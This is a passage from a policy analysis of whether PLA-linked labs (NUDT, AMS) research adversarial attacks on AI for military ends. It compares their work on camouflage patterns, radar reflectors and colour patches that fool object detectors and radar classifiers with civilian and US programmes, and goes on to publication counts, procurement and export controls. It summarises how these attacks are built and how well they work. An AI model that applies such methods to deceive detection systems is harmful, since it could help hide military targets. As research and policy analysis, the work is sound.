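Doctrine is the loosest route from military requirements to research. Under China's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, which Bresnick cites, the PLA was to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, and almost any paper on military AI would fit that instruction. The PLA's theory of *system destruction warfare* is more specific. As Probasco and colleagues describe it, the PLA should paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications, command systems and other parts that the enemy's forces depend on. An NUDT engineer who knew this theory would see why it is useful to have reflectors that make an enemy's radar software misidentify a tank, and why the PLA's own sensors need protection.

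The Central Military Commission (CMC) can also set tasks through bodies such as its equipment department and its science and technology commission. The best-documented example is the Defense Innovation Institute's list of problems from units in the field, which CMC departments helped set up. None of the problems made public so far involves fooling an AI system.

Equipment programmes are a third possibility. The people developing a reconnaissance drone need to know what will mislead its software, and a military laboratory could find out for them. They would probably keep the answer secret.

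Funders vary in how much they direct research. NUDT's laboratory for big data and decision-making publishes a list of topics for applicants. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main civilian funder of basic research, gives most applicants much more freedom to propose their own topics, which other scientists review. Engineers at a military university may still choose a topic with the PLA in mind.

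### Who paid, and what was the target?

Two papers from outside the PLA are useful for comparison. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), from the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, presents a pattern that covers a whole car, as FCA does. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from Beijing University of Chemical Technology, uses small squares of plain colour to hide aircraft from software that analyses overhead images.

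| Work | Target | Sensor | Data | Funders | Use the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA (AMS and Zhejiang University) | Car | Camera | CARLA simulator | NSFC, Hunan grants | Security of vision systems; cars chosen because vehicle surveillance is common |
| Radar reflectors, 2022 (NUDT) | Mostly military vehicles | Radar | MSTAR | National Key R&D Program, NSFC, Changsha | Defence against false reflectors |
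| Cyber defence survey, 2022 (NUDT and Shenzhen University) | Spam, malware and intrusion detectors | None | None (a survey) | Civilian science and talent funds | Safer use of machine learning in cyber defence |
| RAUCA (Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen) | Car | Camera | CARLA simulator | NSFC, National Key R&D Program, Guangdong, Shenzhen and others | Safety of self-driving cars |
| ColorFD (Beijing University of Chemical Technology) | Aircraft | Camera, from above | DIOR, a public set of overhead images | NSFC | Testing how robust overhead detectors are |

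All three papers with PLA authors list civilian funders in their acknowledgements. This is limited evidence of a civilian purpose, because acknowledgements normally list only additional funding, and the PLA already employs these engineers and runs their laboratories. By contrast, the Korean team behind ACTIVE consisted mostly of civilian researchers and received some military funding.

The choice of target is also weak evidence, because it depends largely on what data are available. The PLA engineers in Beijing who ran the FCA experiments hid a car. Their detectors had already been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including cars and trucks but not tanks. Without retraining the detectors, the team couldn't have measured how well a pattern hid a tank. In radar, the standard public images are MSTAR's, and most of them show military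 vehicles, so university researchers in Adelaide disguised tanks.

NUDT did choose its own targets for ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. That choice is also weak evidence of the research's purpose, because civilian vehicles are easier to obtain and a military university would be very unlikely to publish detailed radar images of its own army's tanks.

Other papers are harder to explain as civilian research. The AMS team that hid a simulated person mentioned military applications. NUDT's 2024 radar paper assumes an attacker who intercepts an enemy radar's signals. ChatBIT was meant for studying foreign militaries, and NUDT's headquarters assistant was meant to help battalion commanders during a beach landing.

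A research topic is stronger evidence of military direction if people would rarely choose it without that direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that military direction and academic fashion start as equally likely explanations, and that a laboratory has a 30% chance of working on car camouflage if it is directed and a 25% chance if it follows fashion. Learning that a laboratory works on car camouflage then raises the probability of military direction only from 50% to 55%, since 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25) = 0.55. If the topic is instead an assistant for battalion commanders, and the chances are 30% and 2%, the probability rises to 94%.

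Even then, the military may have given very little direction, because someone who has spent ten years among officers will think of military problems without an order from the Central Military Commission.

### Civilian engineers publish the same attacks

Zhou and colleagues worked on nearly the same problem as Wang and colleagues at AMS, using the same simulator and the same penalty for uneven colours. They added a neural network that transfers light, shadow and fog from the original image to the painted car. They also designed the pattern using images from 16 combinations of four sun heights and four fog densities.

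They then compared their pattern with FCA. The scores are YOLO-V3's average precision, so a lower score means a more effective attack. They used one-twelfth-scale model cars, and a smoke machine made some of the fog.

| Paint | Simulator, mixed weather | Model cars |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70.0 | 77.0 |
| FCA | 55.5 | 49.3 |
| ACTIVE | 43.9 | 23.1 |
| RAUCA | 30.4 | 19.5 |

FCA did better on the model car than in the simulator, as it also had compared with the Korean team's rendered tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because they happened to photograph the models from angles that favour an attack. They also combined FCA's penalty on the detector's output with their own renderer, and YOLO-V3 scored 33.1, close to the 30.4 for their complete method. The AMS team's penalty therefore worked well, and most of FCA's weakness came from its renderer.

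A reader guessing which of the two teams worked for an army might well pick the wrong one. *RAUCA* covers night and fog, which matter to soldiers at least as much as to carmakers, and discusses self-driving cars throughout.

But Harbin Institute of Technology is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which, unlike typical civilian universities, answer to China's industry ministry and work closely with the PLA (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). All seven won AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024, 114 in total. The similarity between FCA and *RAUCA* could therefore mean that both teams followed the same research trend or that both had the same customer in mind.

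Beijing University of Chemical Technology is a better comparison because it isn't one of the seven. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the parts of an aircraft that matter most to the detector. It placed a coloured square on one part after another and recorded how much the detector's confidence changed. It then searched for the best combination of positions and colours for several squares, using only the detector's outputs. The team also tested printed patches in front of a real camera.

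An air force with aircraft parked in the open has an obvious use for such squares. Guo and colleagues mention national defence as one use of overhead detectors. Aircraft are a more plainly military target than FCA's car, although they are also a common category in public collections of overhead images.

Civilian researchers, including two teams at Fudan University, also study how to fool radar software discreetly. Zhang and colleagues limited the energy of their radar patch to make it harder to notice, and they released the code. The other team, also Zhang and colleagues, tried to balance the effectiveness of its warping attack against its visibility.

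The PLA authors' own explanations also fit academic fashion. Wang and colleagues write that earlier camouflage failed when the camera moved to another side, was far away or saw only part of the car. Peng and colleagues complain that earlier researchers had simply carried attacks on photographs over to radar. Both teams present their work as the next step in a published line of research. (Authors generally have to do this to get a paper accepted, so the wording doesn't prove much.)

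Research trends and military requirements may also reinforce each other. The PLA doesn't have to order a paper on car camouflage if its engineers will write one anyway, and it benefits from civilian work too. The AMS team promised to publish FCA's code, and a university improved on the method. The improved code is public, so AMS engineers can now download a better pattern than their own.

### Why a defence contains an attack

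Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which helps to explain why purpose is so hard to read from a paper:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, L for its error, and E for the average over the training images. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part, the maximum, is the attack, which finds the change that does the most harm. The outer part adjusts the network so that even this change does as little harm as possible. An engineer who wants to protect a network has to write the inner part first, and an attacker needs only that part.

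Peng and colleagues did both parts, with S as the set of three-reflector arrangements. They write that defence was their intention and the method's most direct application. To save time in training, they used a weak version of the attack, with one starting guess and 20 rounds of changes. The retrained network still resisted the full attack better than before, and with three reflectors, its average confidence in its remaining wrong answers fell from 91.0% to 80.7%.

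The same paper would help an attacker. Peng and colleagues tested how precisely someone would have to make and place a reflector, and concluded that an attacker need not engineer its material carefully. In a smaller test, one reflector fooled the eight networks 45.6% of the time on average when its starting position was on the vehicle or in the vehicle's shadow, compared with 20.9% when it was on the surrounding ground. This result can help a defender decide which parts of an image to check and an attacker decide where to place the reflector, though the shadow would be a poor choice with a real radar.

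The most useful clue to a paper's purpose is whether it includes a tested defence. Peng and colleagues built and tested one, but none of the five AMS papers on camouflage and light attacks does. At the end of *RAUCA*, Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers train detectors on their camouflage pattern and test them with it before deployment, but they report no such training. Guo and colleagues call their attack a practical way to evaluate robustness and list no defence among their contributions. By this measure, the AMS papers and the civilian ones both look more like attack research than NUDT's first reflector paper does.

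Whether an attack method is better suited to attack or protection also depends on how much the attacker must know about the target model. White-box tests assume full access to the model, which an army would have when checking its own. NUDT's three reflectors worked far better in white-box tests than on networks they weren't designed for, so the 2022 results are more useful for finding weaknesses in the PLA's own classifiers than for defeating someone else's.

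A team that works mostly on transfer is working on the attacker's problem. The AMS team tested FCA mainly on detectors it had not used to design the pattern, and NUDT's 2024 radar paper is entirely about attacking without the opponent's data. The radar paper is also useful for protection, because an enemy trying to fool a Chinese radar would face the same shortage of data. The PLA can use the paper to get some idea of how much protection it gets from keeping its radar images secret. That protection is only partial, since some of the reflector attacks still worked.

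Efforts to hide the change from people suggest attack more than protection. The AMS team matched colours to the background and later arranged stickers to look like graffiti. A tester who only wants to find a detector's mistakes doesn't need to do this, unless a person also checks the images and the test is meant to show whether a disguise gets past both the detector and the person.

Publication is some evidence that the research serves protection or academic ambition rather than attack. An army with a reliable trick against a particular enemy sensor has good reason to keep it secret, because the enemy could use a published example to retrain its software.

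### How American programmes compare

The US military has funded openly defensive work of this kind for years. In 2019 DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), whose researchers developed attacks as well as defences. They published a platform for testing defences and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. That year IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, started TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in trained models. Through a more recent programme, SABER, DARPA aims to build a team that attacks the US military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.

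When GARD funds an American paper, readers know which requirement the work was supposed to meet. They can learn much less from an NSFC grant for a paper from NUDT or AMS. American programmes for deceiving other countries' AI are harder to find in public sources than defensive programmes like GARD. That may be because they are secret, and similar Chinese programmes may be secret too.

The American example also shows that a defensive programme can produce material for attackers. Anyone, including the PLA, can study APRICOT's patches, just as anyone can study FCA. Classifying a whole programme as defensive gives some evidence of what its sponsor wanted, but little evidence of how readers will use the results.

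### Does the PLA buy this kind of work?

If the PLA wanted attacks on AI or protection from them, some of that demand might appear in its purchases. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for notices with Chinese keywords, then judged each one in two separate ways, with a second set of keywords and with a language model. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The researchers left out medical systems, and the public notices don't include secret contracts.

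Of the 2,857 notices they found, 2,090 gave a value. Together these came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Awards were spread widely but not evenly, as 25 organisations won 23% of the contracts. Between May and December the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, or by about 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

They looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

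| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Neither NUDT nor AMS is among the suppliers discussed. This is unsurprising because both belong to the PLA, which is the buyer and can give its own laboratories work without a public tender.

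McFaul and colleagues include test and evaluation technology in their definition of AI-related goods, but they don't say how many contracts were for testing, robustness or work against an opponent's AI. Three of the titles they quote come close:

- Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a module to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error, and for an environment to verify it. McFaul and colleagues think it was probably for assessing robustness.
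- A drone maker in the state-owned aerospace group CASC won one for measures and a model to verify the performance of a drone's sensors.
- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues translate part of its title as "AI Adversarial" and think it may help to stress-test drone targeting.

The Tsinghua title is ambiguous because it uses the word *duikang* (对抗). The word appears in the Chinese term for adversarial examples but also means combat or countermeasures, as in the name of NUDT's college of electronic countermeasures in Hefei. The software might produce images that fool a drone's target recognition, or it might produce opponents for a simulated fight. The public title also replaces some details with "XX".

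Three titles are too few to estimate how common such contracts are, and McFaul and colleagues chose them to illustrate what particular suppliers do. They also gave little attention to the more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, which could easily include a small firm that specialises in testing. Their first list of search terms includes "adversarial training" and "malicious sample", but not "adversarial example", "robustness" or "backdoor". They probably missed few notices as a result, because the list also has broad terms such as "algorithm" and "neural network".

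The PLA's requests for proposals give more detail than the award notices about what it wanted. Besides target-recognition software, Probasco and colleagues found requests for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. NUDT's foundation model failed at a similar task in woodland. The PLA also wants to find camouflaged people, and the AMS work on hiding people could help with this if the camouflage were used to test detectors. No public document shows that anyone has used it that way.

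Many of the requests gave the supplier only three to six months. That is enough time for a company to adapt a product it already sells, but far too little for a project like ATRNet-STAR, which took nearly two years. These tenders are therefore an unlikely source of the research in these papers. A company could still use the results to fill such a tender, if it tests the detector it is selling against a published attack.

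Probasco and colleagues describe no request to test an AI model with adversarial examples, but they discuss only some of the requests they collected and did not count them by technique. One request was for AI tools to detect cyber backdoors. This appears to mean hidden ways into computer networks, since they list the request under network security.

The PLA did ask for protection against two other kinds of deception. It requested software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data. It also requested a system to make deepfakes, so in this field it was openly buying both attack and protection. It wanted face-recognition cameras for the gates of its bases that resist spoofing, for example by checking that the face belongs to a live person. Some of these requests set numerical limits, including fewer than one "erroneous capture" in 10 million. In the public documents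 that Probasco and colleagues describe, the PLA's clearest demand for AI that can resist deception concerns human faces, which the camouflage and radar papers from AMS and NUDT don't study.

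## How much can the published record show?

A published paper is good evidence that its authors could do the work it describes by the time it appeared, but the lack of papers on a topic is much weaker evidence that nobody at NUDT or AMS was working on it. Most of the PLA's AI papers are in Chinese, China has restricted foreign access to the largest database of them, and an unknown share of the research is secret. The United States and Canada also deny some public funding to researchers who work with PLA institutions, which gives authors a reason to conceal where they work.

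### Counting the papers

*The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest public count. It covers papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author who listed an affiliation with the PLA or one of two police forces. The study searched several international databases and CNKI, the Chinese database that Bresnick later used.

Of the AI papers found, 93% were available only in CNKI, compared with 83% of papers on all subjects. Outside CNKI, the search found just 3,734 AI papers from a ten-year period, mostly in English.

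From 2017 to 2019, the security forces' total output fell by about 3%, or just under 1,900 papers, a year. Their AI papers increased by an average of 18%, or 1,116 papers, a year, so their output on all other subjects must have fallen by about 3,000 papers a year. The worldwide total in the same databases also fell, by almost 2% a year, so part of the decline may come from gaps in the databases. Some of the growth in AI papers may also reflect a change of method, since a radar engineer who switched from ordinary statistics to neural networks would start to be counted as publishing on AI while still working on radar.

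To see what the papers were about, Murdick and colleagues grouped papers that tend to cite one another and kept the groups in which at least a quarter of the papers concerned AI. This left 13,093 papers, about a quarter of the AI papers in CNKI.

| Field | All security forces | The category that includes NUDT and AMS |
|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning | 6,661 | 3,190 |
| Computer vision | 5,503 | 2,963 |
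| Robotics | 546 | 304 |
| Natural language processing | 383 | 283 |

Computer vision, which Murdick and colleagues call the most active subfield, is the largest of the three named subfields. The general category is larger still and includes military subjects such as targeting and multi-target tracking. The right-hand column combines NUDT and AMS with the ground force and several other bodies, so it can't show how much either institution published.

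The count has no category for AI security. A paper on hiding a car from a detector mostly cites other papers on detectors, so this method would probably classify it as computer vision, along with papers on building better detectors. A paper on getting past an intrusion detector would probably go into the general category.

A supplement from CSET, the Georgetown centre where the team worked, extends the count to 2020, when AI accounted for 19% of all publications from PLA universities. Their AI output outside CNKI had been growing since 2017, though most of their AI papers were still in Chinese. There appears to be no later count by the same method, and no count that covers AI security separately. The figures therefore predate the AMS team's FCA paper, NUDT's paper on its reflector attack and the release of ChatGPT. More recent studies, such as the RAND survey by Wang and colleagues, are close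 readings of selected articles and don't measure total output.

English papers are still a fair guide to the range of subjects. Murdick and colleagues found 1,690 groups of AI research papers that included Chinese-language work by security-force authors, and all but one also included work by such authors in English. But a group would count even if it had only one such paper in English and 100 in Chinese. Someone who reads only English can learn that the PLA studies a subject but may badly misjudge how much work it does on it.

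### How a search misses papers

An analyst who wants AI security papers from NUDT has to search for both the institution and the subject, and either search can fail.

CSET's published list of English search terms for NUDT's papers includes the university's full name, "NUDT", "National Defense Technology University" and "NDTU". None of these matches "National University of Defence Technology", the British spelling that a Canadian or Australian co-author might use. CSET left some variants out of the published list, so its own search may have caught that spelling, but anyone who copies the list will miss it. Searching for only "Defense Technology" also misses the British spelling, and it brings in AMS papers because the longer name of the Defense Innovation Institute contains those words.

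Searching by subject is no easier. The table shows whether each of two search terms appears in the titles of eight NUDT and AMS papers on attacking, protecting or testing AI.

| Title | "Adversarial example" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|
| *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* | Found | Found |
| *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* | Missed | Found |
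| *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* | Missed | Found |
| *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* | Missed | Found |
| *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyberspace Defense* | Missed | Found |
| *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* | Missed | Found |
| *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* | Missed | Missed |
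| *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* | Missed | Missed |

Searching titles for the field's standard term finds one paper in eight, and searching for the broader word finds six in eight. Searching the abstracts as well would probably find more. In Chinese, the broader word, *duikang*, is ambiguous, so searching for it would also bring in papers on jamming and wargames.

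The analyst finds only the papers that turn up in both searches. If the subject search finds 75% of the relevant papers and the institution search finds 80%, and their failures are unrelated, the analyst ends up with 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of them.

Some authors can't be found by affiliation because they list a different employer. CSET looked for AI papers from the Strategic Support Force and the PLA's equipment department, two bodies that analysts considered important to military AI. It found few in Chinese and none in the mostly English databases from 2010 to 2020. CSET suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations or that the research is classified. Murdick and colleagues relied on self-reported affiliations and did not check for second posts. The FCA paper's first author was at Zhejiang University, and a search for AMS finds the paper only because his co-authors named the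 institute.

Reorganisations can distort publication trends. NUDT's loss of the Wuhan college in 2025, for example, will probably lower its publication totals even if the engineers there continue the same research.

### What never reaches the public

CNKI holds most of the PLA's AI papers. In its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP says China has restricted foreign use of the database, including by American institutions. The committee adds that Chinese authorities often suppress research that conflicts with official ideology. Such suppression probably affects an article on who should control nuclear weapons more than one on radar reflectors.

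An unsuccessful search is also weaker evidence that no papers exist if the analyst has limited access to databases. Searches have found no recent NUDT paper on backdoors in language models. Suppose five exist. A search with a 60% chance of finding each one would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). But if the analyst can't use CNKI and each paper has only a 7% chance of being available elsewhere, the average for AI papers in the 2010s, the analyst would miss all five about 70% of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70).

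A laboratory is also likely to keep its best attacks secret, and it has little reason to write up the ones that failed. Murdick and colleagues think authors probably avoid discussing specific military applications in public. The open papers are therefore likely to include too many simulated successes and too few failures and top results.

Some documents may even be planted to mislead foreign readers. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA is probably worried that foreign agencies will use generative AI to mislead Chinese analysts with convincing false material, and it points out that Chinese agencies could do the same to foreigners. Nothing suggests that any of the camouflage or radar papers is fake, and other researchers have rebuilt and tested FCA, but a vague report of a new command system is much harder to check.

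### Patents, purchases and exercises

Other documents, such as patents, can fill some of these gaps. Patents sometimes reveal what equipment was used, though they don't prove that a system works. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) found patents from as recently as June 2025 that show military-linked institutes using Nvidia chips. The documents don't show when the chips left the United States, so the institutes may have bought them before Washington restricted sales in 2022.

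Procurement notices show what PLA units wanted to buy, apart from secret purchases. Probasco et al. and McFaul et al. have studied such notices.

Competitions can show what a service wants before it buys anything. Murdick and colleagues describe a $1.1 million contest that the PLA Rocket Force held for university teams in 2020. The Rocket Force asked for image recognition that would work against cluttered backgrounds and could help guide ballistic missiles.

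Military exercises would be the best evidence that a method has moved beyond laboratory research, because soldiers have to use it against an opponent who is trying to stop them. Public accounts of exercises, such as the newspaper story about the Defense Innovation Institute's AI system, rarely give enough detail to show this.

The evidence is strongest when several kinds of documents support the same conclusion. Murdick and colleagues found that the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, published dozens of papers on *steganography*, or hiding messages inside images or other data. The force also filed a patent on the subject in 2015, and its engineering university won five national awards for related projects in 2020. For the attacks on detectors and radar classifiers, almost all the public evidence consists of papers.

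### Who works with them?

The outside partners that are easiest to identify are civilian institutions in China, such as Zhejiang University, Shenzhen University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Foreign scientists also write papers with PLA researchers, but the available counts cover all subjects rather than AI security alone. In January 2023, Canada's *Globe and Mail* reported that researchers at 50 Canadian universities had published with scientists connected to China's military since 2005. They had written 240 papers with NUDT scientists in the previous five years, according to The Peak's *Feds list over 100 foreign institutions deemed security risks for tech research*. Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) identifies joint papers between British organisations and more than 50 institutes that it links to the PLA. Strider, which sells intelligence on such risks,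 includes state arms companies and the Seven Sons universities in that category, as well as the PLA's own laboratories.

The congressional committee used a similarly broad definition. It found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that had both Pentagon support and Chinese partners. Slightly more than half involved what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. *Containment Breach*, the report of a parallel investigation of the Energy Department by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 4,350 comparable papers, again with about half linked to defence. These totals don't show how many papers had authors from NUDT or AMS, or how many were about deceiving AI.

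### The restrictions

In February 2015, the US Commerce Department put NUDT on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and other parts to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were being used in work on nuclear explosives. The listing had nothing to do with AI security. Officials were to consider each licence application on its merits.

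US officials tightened the rule four years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reports that NUDT had since obtained goods under another name and at four addresses that weren't on the list. The name was Hunan Guofang Keji University, in which "Guofang Keji" is Chinese for "defence technology". The notice spells the second word both "Keji" and "Kei", which shows why searching by name is difficult. Since then, officials have treated refusal as the default for licence applications.

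The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which belongs to AMS, and 11 of its institutes. The Bureau cites biotechnology for military use, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The rule doesn't mention the Defense Innovation Institute or any other AMS unit that studies AI.

The Entity List controls exports and doesn't by itself forbid joint papers. The committee complained in 2025 that Pentagon-funded researchers could, in many cases, still work with listed organisations. Another American list, named after Section 1286 of a 2018 law, deals with research directly. Since October 2025, the Pentagon has been unable to fund *fundamental research*, the kind that scientists normally publish, if it involves an institution on that list.

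| Measure | NUDT | AMS | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | On the list since 2015 | Medical academy and 11 institutes added in 2021 | Exporters need a licence |
| US Section 1286 list | On the list, with three other names | Medical academy only | No Pentagon money for joint fundamental research |
| Canada's research list | On the list | On the list | Applicants for some federal grants must declare that they have no funding from the institution |

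The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* doesn't name AMS itself or Zhejiang University, the two institutions behind FCA. It includes Fudan University, whose researchers have also published attacks on radar classifiers. Fudan was one of three prominent civilian universities that the Pentagon added in July 2026, according to the research company Kharon. A Pentagon-funded American may therefore face a clearer ban on working with Fudan than with the AMS engineers who designed FCA, although other rules could still apply.

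The Government of Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) names AMS directly, and UNN's *Canada to block access to its technological research* reports that NUDT is also on the list. The Canadian rule applies to grants in fields the government considers sensitive, and officials promised spot checks. Strider says the British system still depends largely on voluntary compliance.

### Does cutting contact help?

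The congressional committee makes the fullest case for restriction. It argues that scientific openness depends on trust and reciprocity, and that Chinese institutions benefit from foreign research while China limits access to its own. Its strongest example, from materials science, is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The document says that a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The Pentagon had funded the professor's other work.

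John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, proposed a law to end federal science funding for researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by foreign adversaries and pose a security risk. In September 2025, the committee announced that he had led its passage as part of the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet finished that bill.

The committee says some Pentagon officials disagree with it and think fundamental research should stay open if it is neither classified nor subject to export controls. The Chinese government has said that scientific cooperation benefits both countries and helps them deal with global problems, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. Canadian universities asked for an extra $200 million to help make up for the funding restrictions, and the Canadian government's announcement included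 $50 million in additional grants.

Another argument against restriction is that contact lets foreigners see what the PLA is doing. Murdick and colleagues partly support this, having found that open publications are a useful signal of military priorities, but they took no position on joint research. The Korean team that found FCA's weakness and the Australian team that criticised NUDT's reflectors needed the PLA engineers' published work but not a partnership with them. A co-author might also learn which experiments failed, what data the laboratory had and who had moved to another unit, which publications usually omit.

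The PLA can learn from a foreign partner in the same way. A ban on joint papers won't stop an AMS engineer from downloading a Korean camouflage pattern, but it can limit access to private data, equipment and years of practical advice. The case for restricting close, long-term partnerships is therefore stronger than the case for restricting methods that are already public.

Restrictions may also make the record less reliable. After the United States put NUDT on the Entity List, the university obtained goods under an unfamiliar name. There is no public evidence that its AI security researchers have hidden their affiliation, but a PLA engineer with a second post at a civilian university now has more reason to list only the civilian affiliation.
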